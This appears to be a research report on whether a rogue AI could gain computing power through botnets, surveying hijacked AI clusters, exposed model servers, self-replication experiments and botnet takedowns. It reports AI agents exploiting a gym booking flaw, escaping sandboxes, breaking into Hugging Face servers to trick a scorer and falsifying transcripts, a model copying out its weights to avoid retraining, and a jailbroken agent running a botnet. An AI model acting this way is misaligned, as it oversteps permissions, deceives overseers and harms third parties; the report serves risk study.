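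One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines, and Oligo put the cost of renting it at over $3 million a year. That would rent roughly 85 to 115 A100s around the clock. Oligo doesn't say how many of the machines had graphics chips, so the cluster may have had far fewer chips than that. Still, this one break-in may have given the criminals hardware approaching the "tens to hundreds" of chips in the March report's estimate, already linked together and set up for AI work, which no number of hijacked TV boxes could provide.

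The criminals tried to keep the clusters for themselves. Their software shut down rival miners and other programs that used a lot of processing power, sometimes including the owner's legitimate work. It also blocked connections to competitors' mining services and tried to stop other intruders from getting back in. PCPJack's reasons for removing a rival were unclear, but these criminals wanted the processing power for their own mining. Because their software looked for heavy processor use, among other signs, it would probably have shut down an AI model running on the same cluster early on.

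Oligo reported the group to GitLab, a code-sharing site the criminals used to send out updates, and GitLab removed the account on 5 November. By 10 November the group was back on a similar site, GitHub. GitHub blocked it a week later, but the group had a new account there within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz thought the criminals must have automated the recovery because it was so quick. Closing the accounts also didn't repair the clusters.

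Some owners had left clusters worth millions open to anyone, and the campaign may have run for more than a year before Oligo exposed it. This is evidence against the argument, made by sceptics on LessWrong, that owners watch valuable AI hardware closely and soon notice theft. But Oligo doesn't say how long the criminals kept any particular cluster. The criminals also used only part of a cluster's capacity to avoid attention, which suggests they expected owners to notice heavier use.

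It is also unclear how many clusters they controlled. Oligo reports more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, up from a few thousand when it published its first findings in March 2024. Anyone on the internet could contact an exposed server, but Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that "a portion" of them were confirmed as vulnerable or already under an intruder's control, and that some were decoys set up by researchers. The number of hijacked servers could be a small fraction of 230,000.

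### Model servers that anyone can use

Strangers can use some AI models without breaking in, because the owners leave them open. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer, accepts requests only from that computer by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey with the search company Censys, found 175,108 reachable Ollama machines in 130 countries over 293 days.

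Most of the machines weren't dependable. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity, and over a third of the total appeared only once. Some of these may have been home computers that reappeared under a new address, the same problem that inflated the count of Torpig infections. The researchers identified about 5,000 capable machines that were available 87 per cent of the time on average.

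These machines mostly ran small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72 per cent of the model versions that SentinelLABS recorded used 4-bit compression. A decent gaming PC can run models like that. The survey therefore found many servers where someone could use a modest AI for free, but few signs of servers that could run a leading one.

Access to an exposed model is also much more limited than control of the machine. A stranger can send the model questions at the owner's expense, which could be useful for writing spam or phishing messages in bulk, but that access alone doesn't let them install a different model. Some of the 48 per cent of machines that advertised a connection between the model and other software may be exceptions, since a model that can run programs might do so for anyone who asks. SentinelLABS counted all of these machines as reachable and didn't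 claim that anyone had compromised them.

TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* describes a much smaller survey, in which Cybernews researchers found 98 servers running OpenWebUI, a web interface for AI models, with no login. Intruders had already compromised 45 of them, and only 11 were working normally. Some had carried the malware for over a year. It would be a mistake to apply that compromise rate to all 175,108 Ollama machines, because the sample was small and its servers were very poorly protected.

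Criminals have started to look for AI servers in particular. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes a botnet, still at an early stage in July 2026, whose operators made exposed AI services their top target. A larger one followed in October. Kapko (2026), in *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*, reported that it had compromised more than 3,400 servers and that its malware found its control servers through addresses hidden in a poem. Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reported that most of the compromised systems were AI tools, including Ollama.

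As that title indicates, PoeLLM's operators used the servers to mine cryptocurrency, like the ShadowRay group before them. Both groups chose mining even though the machines were set up for AI, probably because mining turns processing power into money without a customer, while AI output has value only to someone who wants it. A rogue AI would want that output for itself, so it might value these servers more than the criminals who now control them do.

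Not every hijacked server is powerful, though. Darktrace describes intruders who left their control panel open for anyone to read. It listed 141 infected servers, 45 of them still online. Most had one or two processor cores and less than 4 GB of memory, so they were no better for running an AI model than a $55 TV box. Many were already working at full capacity, perhaps because another criminal was mining cryptocurrency on them.

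### Stolen AI accounts

An intruder who wants a leading model can use a stolen login to a paid AI service. The login gives access to a far better model than any of the exposed servers offer, and the provider supplies the hardware.

Companies often keep such logins in a gateway, a program that holds the keys to several AI services and passes on requests from the company's staff and software. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at several kinds of AI server. At one gateway running LiteLLM, the intruders stole credentials, got into the database behind it, secured lasting access to the machine and made money from its processing power. On another AI system, RAGFlow, they altered the software to capture new keys as the owner entered them, so changing the keys would not have locked the intruders out.

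Other intruders look for servers they can use without breaking in. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that the security company GreyNoise had seen people systematically scanning the internet for badly configured servers that might let them use commercial AI models. The scans don't show how many people found a way in. Neither GreyNoise's finding nor Microsoft's includes a total for stolen accounts, so nobody can tell from them how much AI use criminals obtain this way.

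A rogue AI using a stolen AI account could lose access at any moment, because the provider runs the model, can look for suspicious requests, and can cancel the key. The March report calls relying on such access a single point of failure. Unless the provider offers the rogue AI's own model, the account would only give it help from a different AI, and it would still need somewhere to run.

A stolen cloud account avoids part of this problem, because an intruder can load any model onto the account's computers. But an AI can only load its own weights if it has a copy of them, and companies that keep their weights private guard the files. An AI from one of those companies would first have to steal its weights from its developer, and a botnet would not make that easier.

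Each of the two sorts of theft can also lead to the other. Lumelsky and Elbaz found many cloud credentials on the clusters in the ShadowRay campaign, so a criminal who broke in to mine cryptocurrency could also gain access to computers elsewhere.

### The Mycelium advertisement

In July 2026 a seller on an underground forum advertised a botnet that would combine nearly all of this. Morag (2026), in *Mycelium Framework*, analysed the offer for the security company Flare and called it the first they had seen that presented a botnet as an AI service. The seller said the software would check each infected machine for useful resources, such as a graphics processor, an installed model or a stolen key to a paid AI service. It would then give each machine suitable work, including writing scam messages, cracking passwords and developing new attacks.

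Nobody has confirmed anything beyond the advertisement's existence. The seller provided no source code and no proof that the software runs. Flare found no other trace of it in its own records or other underground sources. No researcher has reported a machine infected with it, and no customer has come forward. Morag suspected that an AI had helped write the 1,700-word advertisement and thought much of it read like wild exaggeration.

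Morag nevertheless considered the design feasible, because criminals have used nearly every component before. That is a fair reason to take the idea seriously, but weak evidence about this particular product. Getting the parts to work together across thousands of unreliable machines would be most of the work, and a seller with no working software could have copied the list of parts from published research. Flare also sells monitoring of underground forums, so it has some commercial interest in what is found there.

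Even taken at face value, the offer wouldn't turn ordinary infected computers into a powerful AI. As Morag describes it, the best work would go to machines with stolen access to a leading model, and bulk work such as spam would go to machines that already ran their own model. Computers with only an ordinary processor, which would be nearly all of those in most existing botnets, would get minor jobs such as scanning and passing on requests.

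## AI systems tested on, or running, compromised machines

Nobody has shown that the Mycelium software exists, but researchers have tested some of what its seller promised. In two experiments published in May and June 2026, AI agents followed instructions to break into computers on test networks and used them to run more copies of themselves. Real cases that year included a criminal whose AI assistant ran his small botnet, and a large group of AI agents that broke into another company's servers without being asked.

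### A model that copies itself to a hacked server

Researchers had already shown that a model could copy itself to another computer if given access. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could also break in by itself, and whether the copy could then do the same to another machine. They work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities.

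Most of the runs used two simulated machines on a server with data-centre graphics chips. One machine ran the AI agent, and the other ran a website with a single security flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. A run counted as a success if the agent broke in, copied a model and its supporting software across, and got the copy to answer requests. The researchers tested ten models in more than 1,000 runs. Four were open-weight Qwen models, which copied their own weights. The other six were Anthropic and OpenAI models that had no access to their own weights, so they copied the largest Qwen model's weights.

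The table gives the results for seven of the ten models against the first test website.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
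| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The rates that Air and colleagues emphasise exclude runs in which the model refused. That makes sense for measuring ability, but GPT-5.4 would have refused a criminal more than half the time. The samples are also small. The models are old, and the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent between two releases nine months apart, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

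Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. The largest Qwen model gained control in 64 per cent of such runs and produced a working copy in 19 per cent. If someone else's malware had already opened the machine, these models could have skipped the break-in, but they would still have had to make the copy, which is where they usually failed. The researchers had made the break-in easy, though, so an existing infection might help more against a harder target.

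The copies could also attack other machines. In the simulated network, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9 per cent of runs against a second target and 6 per cent against a third, again excluding refusals. Both rates count only runs that started from a working copy, so the chance of succeeding against all three targets in a row is much lower, about one in a thousand if the stages are independent.

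Qwen3.6-27B completed a whole chain outside the simulation. The researchers rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the model one instruction on the first. It spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time, before the researchers stopped it. This single demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

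### A worm that works out its own attacks

An ordinary computer worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it stops spreading once owners have fixed the flaws it uses. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues asked whether an AI model could power a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine it targets.

The researchers' test network imitated a company network, with 33 virtual machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They planted at least one weakness in each machine. The worm used a single open-weight model from 2025, which the researchers don't name and which fits on one data-centre chip.

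The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 per cent. (The paper gives the share under full control as 73.8 per cent, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent.) Only 306 of 954 attempts produced a working copy, but the worm made up for this by repeatedly retrying difficult machines. It took about five days to reach half the network, whereas the Palisade agents took 30 to 60 minutes for each copy. The worm faced a much wider range of targets, and its model had to work through hundreds of steps for each one.

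The worm's design relies on captured machines with graphics chips to run the model. The 15 main runs didn't fully test this, because Guan and colleagues had only 30 chips and let every copy of the worm use a shared pool. They acknowledge that the pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single captured chip. In a separate test on machines with their own chips, the worm got both the model and a new copy of itself running in 22 of 32 attempts.

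The researchers also helped the model a lot by writing the software that organised its work, giving it reference material on known flaws and supplying ready-made tools for copying itself. On three machines with flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts by drawing on published information. Without such human help, small models tend to lose track of what they have already tried. Even with it, mistakes in the attack code caused two-thirds of the failed break-ins.

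In effect, the worm built its own botnet. Its copies shared stolen passwords and skipped machines that other copies had already taken. The weaknesses the researchers planted were all software flaws, bad settings or poor security habits, and none was another criminal's malware. The experiment therefore can't show whether the worm would have used an existing infection.

### Undefended test networks

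The main objection to both experiments is that their test networks were easier to attack than defended real ones. In the worm study, every machine had a security flaw and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. In the Palisade study, the researchers told the agents which machine to attack, and each website exposed login details in places where real websites rarely store them.

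Outside experts also doubted that a large model could move around unnoticed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, who said copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. The weights in the Palisade study were about 119 GB, and the experts expected transfers that large to stand out on a monitored network. Watkins was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

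Air and colleagues concede that their targets were easy, but say that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other researchers have found models' hacking skills improving separately. They also point out that companies working with AI routinely move files of this size, and that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. The median is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers intruders of every kind, most of whom presumably move far less data.

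Guan and colleagues reply that they left out defences to test only the model's ability to reason about unfamiliar machines. They also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. They think the limits apply to this prototype, and that a better model would make fewer of the coding mistakes that held the worm back. They add that most real attacks exploit known flaws and bad settings, much like the ones they planted.

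The objection applies most strongly to well-run company networks. The defences of machines in a botnet have already failed at least once, so the test networks may resemble those machines more closely. However, an earlier intruder may have closed off the way it got in.

Air and colleagues think an AI's biggest obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers that have suitable graphics chips and are reachable from the internet. The criminals behind ShadowRay 2.0 found such servers, so the obstacle doesn't seem insurmountable.

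### RepliBench

The UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench in 2025, which separately tests four areas of skill involved in replication: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing a model on new computers, and staying in operation there. According to Air and colleagues' summary of the results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on each of 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

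RepliBench scores each skill separately, so a model can do well on it without being able to carry out the whole sequence. If four stages were independent, a model with a 60 per cent chance of completing each one would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. The Palisade experiment tested the stages together but covered a narrower set of skills. Its agents didn't have to earn money, for example, or steal weights from a company that guarded them.

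The institute's December 2025 trends report put the success rate on its replication tests at 60 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, according to Air and colleagues. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

Models have tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them a reason to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control group. Such experiments suggest that whether a model tries to copy itself can depend as much on its circumstances as on its skills.

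### An AI assistant that ran a criminal's botnet

Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used Gemini CLI, Google's AI coding agent, to run a working botnet. The company analysed more than 200 of his session logs. CybersecAsia's *Jailbroken AI deploys and migrates botnet infrastructure in six minutes* (2026) reports that he controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and used them to reach a patient database.

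On 23 March 2026 he gave the AI one short instruction in Russian about moving the botnet's control server. Within six minutes it had read a guide to the move, set up a new rented server and brought the botnet's systems back online. Over about a month of sessions, the AI produced 89 per cent of the commands and he entered the rest. That split measures the volume of work and is weak evidence of who was in charge. He chose the goals, and he had supplied instructions designed to get round Gemini's safety rules. The AI still refused at least one request, for a tool that would spread by itself.

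Everything needed to rebuild the control system fitted into three short text files, so he might have recovered from a takedown of the server within minutes. But operators could also recover quickly without an AI's help, as Kimwolf's did within hours when Lumen blocked their servers. The botnet also had only eight computers, so moving it to a new server is only weak evidence that an AI could do the same for two million TV boxes while defenders were trying to stop it.

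This AI wasn't rogue, because a human directed it throughout, but the criminal had given it most of what an outsider needs for a takeover. The Santa Barbara researchers had to work out which domain names Torpig would use next, while this AI already had access to the botnet's control system. If an AI in that position stopped obeying its operator, it would control a botnet without having to hijack one. Gemini runs on Google's computers, so Google could have cut off the criminal's access by closing the account. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't do that if a criminal ran the model on a private server.

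### Agents that took what nobody had granted

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, published in August 2026, begins with a much smaller case. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a full fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, without mentioning hacking, it found that the system let one customer cancel another's booking, and it removed a stranger from the list.

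Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another agent, an unreleased OpenAI model, that escaped from its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and posted to GitHub. OpenAI paused the model.

Live Science reports that scientists linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba described an experimental agent that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This is the case closest to ordinary botnet crime, but the article gives it only one sentence and doesn't say whose computers did the mining, so it is weak evidence that an AI would seize strangers' machines for money.

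### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began inside OpenAI and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data shared by developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into some of the company's production servers. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

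OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

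The agents turned an internal service that supplied them with software into a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Agents also used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, where one found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face logins.

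From 11 July the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, 41 of them according to OpenAI's technical report. In under 13 hours, the agents went from access to one server to administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's clusters. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. The agents don't seem to have been trying to survive or spread. Many already had the answers but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. One agent described the attack in its recorded reasoning as "potentially outside intended scope", but most of the agents then on the message board joined in.

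During the attack, one agent built a tool for sending commands to the hijacked servers remotely. This turned at least some of the 41 servers into a small botnet that the agents had created themselves. The agents also got in each other's way, as rival criminals do. OpenAI quotes a message in which one agent complained that another's hijacked servers were holding up its work and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

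Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring, while OpenAI was slower to notice. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious scanning on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It could then stop the tests and restrict access to the weights because the models were running on its own computers. If they had moved to hijacked servers, as the models in the two experiments did, OpenAI could not have switched them off so easily.

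The account of what the agents did is unusually detailed, but it has gaps. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read without AI help. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed other cases.

### The nearest thing to a takeover

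None of these tests or incidents shows an AI taking over an existing botnet on its own initiative. People started both experiments and told the agents to spread. The botnet in the dental clinic already belonged to the man giving the orders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so, but they broke into the servers on their own instead of taking over an existing botnet.

The closest parallel happened inside OpenAI on 19 July. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents running on a different model found keys and tools that the earlier agents had left in the software service, and used them to regain administrator access. This resembles taking over an abandoned botnet, because the later agents used access that others had obtained. It was much easier, though, because they found the keys in a system they were already using, whereas Sekoia had to identify the right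 internet address and then buy it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had likewise started with logins they found in public. An AI that behaved this way could hijack a botnet without setting out to. If it came across a control server with no password, or the keys to one, it might use the server simply because that helped with its task.

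## Botnet takedowns from Emotet to Sality

An AI that hijacked a botnet could, like any other operator, lose it to a takedown, a legal and technical operation that cuts operators off from their infected devices. Takedowns also show how hard hijacking is, because defenders often have to take command of a botnet to shut it down.

### How a takedown works

Investigators first work out how the infected devices receive commands. They reverse-engineer the malware and, if they can get into the operator's servers, copy the records there. They try to find every server and domain name the devices might contact, because an operator with one working connection left may be able to use it to recover the whole botnet, as Torpig's operators did through Mebroot.

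Next, defenders try to block all these routes at about the same time. Police seize the servers or get hosting companies to disconnect them, and registrars hand over the domain names, usually under a court order. The servers are often in several countries, so police forces have to coordinate.

Defenders can then point the seized domain names at a sinkhole, a server they control. The infected devices keep making contact, and the sinkhole records each device's internet address and the time of contact but sends no orders. The malware stays on the devices, so somebody has to keep paying for the domain names and running the sinkhole.

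Defenders can't identify a device's owner from its IP address alone, because usually only the internet provider knows which customer was using that address at the time. The Shadowserver Foundation therefore passes sinkhole records to providers and to national response teams, which coordinate a country's response to computer break-ins. NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cyber security centre, says the aim is to get as many infections as possible cleaned up. The owner still has to read the warning and act on it.

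In some takedowns, defenders also remove the malware by sending an uninstaller through the operator's command channel. To do this, they need working control of the botnet and legal authority to change software on other people's computers. The March 2026 operation against Kimwolf and three other botnets doesn't seem to have included this step.

### Emotet

Emotet infected Windows PCs through spam with malicious attachments. Its operators then let other criminals install malware on those PCs, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In January 2021, police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of Emotet's infrastructure (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). It included at least 700 servers, according to Paganini's *Operation Reacharound* (2021).

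The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that investigators found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021. More than 45,000 of them were in the United States. These figures cover nine and a half months, so the number infected on any one day was probably much lower.

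Computers infected with Emotet regularly downloaded updates from its servers. Police outside the United States replaced the malware on those servers with their own file, which the computers downloaded at their next update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators. *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021), from Hong Kong's computer emergency team, HKCERT, reports that police also arrested two people, and that German police used Emotet's infrastructure to deliver a module that uninstalled the malware on 25 April.

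Emotet was back by mid-November, almost ten months after the seizure and less than seven after the uninstallation. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, were installing a new version of Emotet on computers they already controlled. Cryptolaemus, a research group that had helped police with the takedown, told the outlet that the two gangs had worked this way before. The group thought the new botnet was still small and had seen no spam from it. However, *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) documents Emotet spam dated 15 November, so the operators were trying to infect new victims almost at once.

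Emotet's operators rebuilt their botnet without hijacking one, because the gang behind TrickBot let them use its machines. Emotet had installed TrickBot on victims' computers in earlier years, and the police file didn't remove that kind of malware. TrickBot may therefore have returned to Emotet some computers that police had cleaned in April. A rogue AI without such partners would find it harder to recover from a similar takedown.

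### Qakbot

In August 2023, the FBI combined traffic redirection and malware removal in one operation against Qakbot, a botnet that also gave ransomware gangs a way into companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, agents got into the botnet's infrastructure and redirected its traffic through their own servers. They used those servers to make the infected computers download a file that uninstalled Qakbot. The file did not remove other malware from the computers.

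The department counted more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States, but that total had built up over about four years. Shadowserver Foundation's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) explains that the FBI had copied the criminals' own database of infections, which ran from July 2019 to August 2023. Many of those computers had probably been cleaned or thrown away by the time of the operation. The department didn't announce how many ran the uninstaller.

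The database was still useful for warning people. Shadowserver used it to send a special report covering infections in 230 countries and territories. Someone whose computer was infected with Qakbot in 2021 could still have other malware from that time, or passwords that criminals had copied.

The operation also seized more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency from the group. Investigators had found evidence that Qakbot's administrators received fees connected to about $58 million in ransoms over 18 months. This income depended on ransomware gangs, who paid the administrators a share of the ransoms for access to victims.

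US prosecutors say the group kept working for those gangs without the botnet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* summarises an indictment alleging that a Moscow man and his partners switched to flooding companies with spam and then tricking employees into granting them access. The latest alleged attacks on US victims were in January 2025, about 17 months after the takedown. If the allegations are true, the group lost its botnet but kept its customers, who mattered more to its income.

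### Sality's 23 years

Emotet and Qakbot had servers that police could seize. Sality was a peer-to-peer botnet of Windows PCs, so no single seizure could stop it. Researchers first saw the malware in 2003, before it became peer-to-peer, and its operator controlled it until 31 August 2026.

*Peer Pressure* (2026), by CrowdStrike, which did the technical work for the takedown, gives two reasons why Sality lasted. It had no central server, and it attached itself to program files, so it spread whenever people shared those files or carried them on USB drives. New infections kept appearing without any effort from the operator, much as they did with the abandoned PlugX worm.

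Sality was also hard to attack from inside. In their 2013 paper *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues tested the resilience of several peer-to-peer botnets. Help Net Security's *Researches test resilience of P2P botnets* reports their finding that Sality's reputation scheme made attacks much more complicated. Each machine gave more credit to peers that had answered reliably, so a new peer couldn't easily push out established ones. One of the researchers, Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, was still working on Sality when the company helped bring it down 13 years later.

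The botnet seems to have earned little for its age. For its last eight years it mainly distributed EggJagger, a program that detects when a victim copies a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with one of the operator's. CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger stole at least $150,000, or about $19,000 a year. That would rent two suitable chips continuously at the dollar an hour each that Segerie assumed. The operator did better by holding the coins, whose value peaked at about $1.35 million in January 2025, and may have earned more from other malware.

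Sality could still be put to new uses quickly. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, its operator used it to flood a Ukrainian web forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv.

### How defenders turned Sality against itself

Each infected machine kept a list of other infected machines it could contact. It regularly checked whether they were still online and dropped those that had stopped responding. This kept the botnet together as owners switched off or replaced their PCs. But the malware could not verify a new peer's identity, so any computer that was reachable from the internet and replied correctly could join.

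CrowdStrike's computers joined the botnet as peers and got other machines to replace the genuine entries in their peer lists with the company's sinkholes. The company started with the publicly reachable machines that relayed most of the orders. Most of the others were behind home or office routers, so it couldn't contact them directly. It waited for them to contact a sinkhole and then cleared their lists. In the end, the infected machines' lists contained only defenders' machines.

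The machines still had lists of web addresses for downloading more malware, so police acted against those addresses at the same time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that US agencies seized domains in the United States while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe.

The operator couldn't easily have fixed the weakness, because a new version of Sality would have competed with the old one for the same program files, splitting the botnet instead of upgrading it. CrowdStrike points out that this made every flaw in Sality's communication system permanent.

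Sality took a long time to disrupt. Researchers had used the same general technique against two other peer-to-peer botnets, GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017, but Sality needed its own version. Werner told Reuters that this was the most complex botnet takeover CrowdStrike had ever done, according to Martin (2026) in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had also been helping national forces find and remove parts of the botnet's infrastructure since 2017.

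Sality shows that being able to break up a botnet doesn't always mean being able to command it. Its machines accepted unknown computers as peers, but they checked the digital signature on any malware they received, and only the operator had the key to produce that signature. An AI as skilled as CrowdStrike's researchers might have been able to isolate the machines, but it would still have needed the key, or a flaw in the check, to make them run its own software. PlugX had no reliable check of this kind, so $7 was enough to gain full control.

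The operation did not clean the machines, and CrowdStrike warns that malware already installed on them remains active. EggJagger may keep redirecting payments to the operator because it can replace a copied address without new orders. Shadowserver is trying to reach the owners through their internet providers, and one of its directors told Reuters that such machines can still give intruders a foothold inside organisations.

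Police announced no arrests. CrowdStrike believes the group behind Sality is based in Bashkortostan, Russia, but nobody has publicly named the operator. CrowdStrike regards the botnet as beyond recovery, while Martin notes that the operator might try to rebuild it or set up something else. Both could be right, since the operator could start again without recovering any of the old machines.

### Three figures for one botnet

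Reports of the takedown gave Sality's size as 15,000, one million or 11 million. The figures don't conflict, because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 15,000 | Infected machines still in the botnet at the time of the takedown |
| Up to 1 million | Infected machines at the botnet's peak |
| More than 11 million | Different internet addresses linked to the botnet to date |

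The two larger figures come from Europol, and The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) reports them as stated. Some other coverage was less careful. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, wrote that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices, counting every address as a separate machine. The Brussels Times' headline, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), could suggest that the botnet still had a million machines.

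Torpig's machines used nearly seven IP addresses each in ten days. A PC that carried Sality for several years could have used hundreds, so the number of machines ever infected was probably far below 11 million.

Someone who had hijacked Sality in August 2026 would have gained about 15,000 machines, or 1.5 per cent of its peak. The botnet had lost nearly all its machines before the takedown, presumably because owners replaced old PCs and antivirus programs removed the malware. The remaining machines were probably old or neglected, and so poorly suited to running an AI model.

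### Gootloader

The Gootloader takedown followed on 12 November 2026. Criminals had hacked WordPress websites and used them to offer fake legal documents. Visitors who downloaded one infected their computers, and the criminals sold ransomware gangs access to those computers.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that, with a court's permission, the department and its partners removed the malware from more than 100 servers, some of which hosted hacked WordPress sites. US agencies also seized domain names that the criminals used. Europol counted 14 servers and 218 domains taken down and 681 infected websites cleaned, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026). The 681 websites could well have shared the 100 or so servers in the department's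 count, and the 14 servers were probably the criminals' own.

Cleaning the websites stops them from infecting more visitors but doesn't remove the malware from computers already infected. The Justice Department says at least 25,000 computers have been infected since 2018 but doesn't say how many still are. Shadowserver is helping to find and notify the owners of infected computers, as it did after the Qakbot and Sality takedowns.

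Gootloader was small, but the department links it to ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims, with losses of about $28.8 million, or roughly $650,000 each. These losses can include repairs and lost business, so they may exceed what the criminals earned. Even so, the contrast with Sality's $150,000 suggests that a few dozen computers inside companies can be worth more to an intruder than many thousands of home PCs.

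The same police operation took down 102 servers used by StealC, a password-stealing program. Police had already seized StealC servers in June, five months earlier. Otto doesn't say whether the criminals had set up the 102 servers since then or police had missed them the first time.

### How long the effects last

In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues studied 12 disruptions of spam botnets and spam businesses between 2008 and 2013. They used a spam trap that had received 127 billion messages over ten years. The trap was a domain with email addresses that nobody had ever used or published, so everything it received was spam. For each of 260 internet providers, they calculated the number of IP addresses sending spam per customer. They then modelled how this rate normally changed from week to week and estimated how much each takedown had shifted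 it.

The rate fell immediately after six of the 12 takedowns, but it was lower over the full six weeks in only three cases. The researchers found no later changes that they could attribute to a takedown. The table lists the six takedowns with an immediate fall, along with Waledac and Mariposa. For Bredolab, Coreflood and Grum, the six-week figure also includes the effect of another disruption shortly before the takedown.

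| Takedown | Main method | Change in first week | Change over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Cutting communications | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa, 2009 | Taking over control servers | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac, 2010 | Cutting communications | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Seizing equipment, arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, 2011 | Seizing equipment | −20.2% | −13.9% |
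| Coreflood, 2011 | Cutting communications | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Grum, 2012 | Cutting communications | −11.3% | +49.4% |
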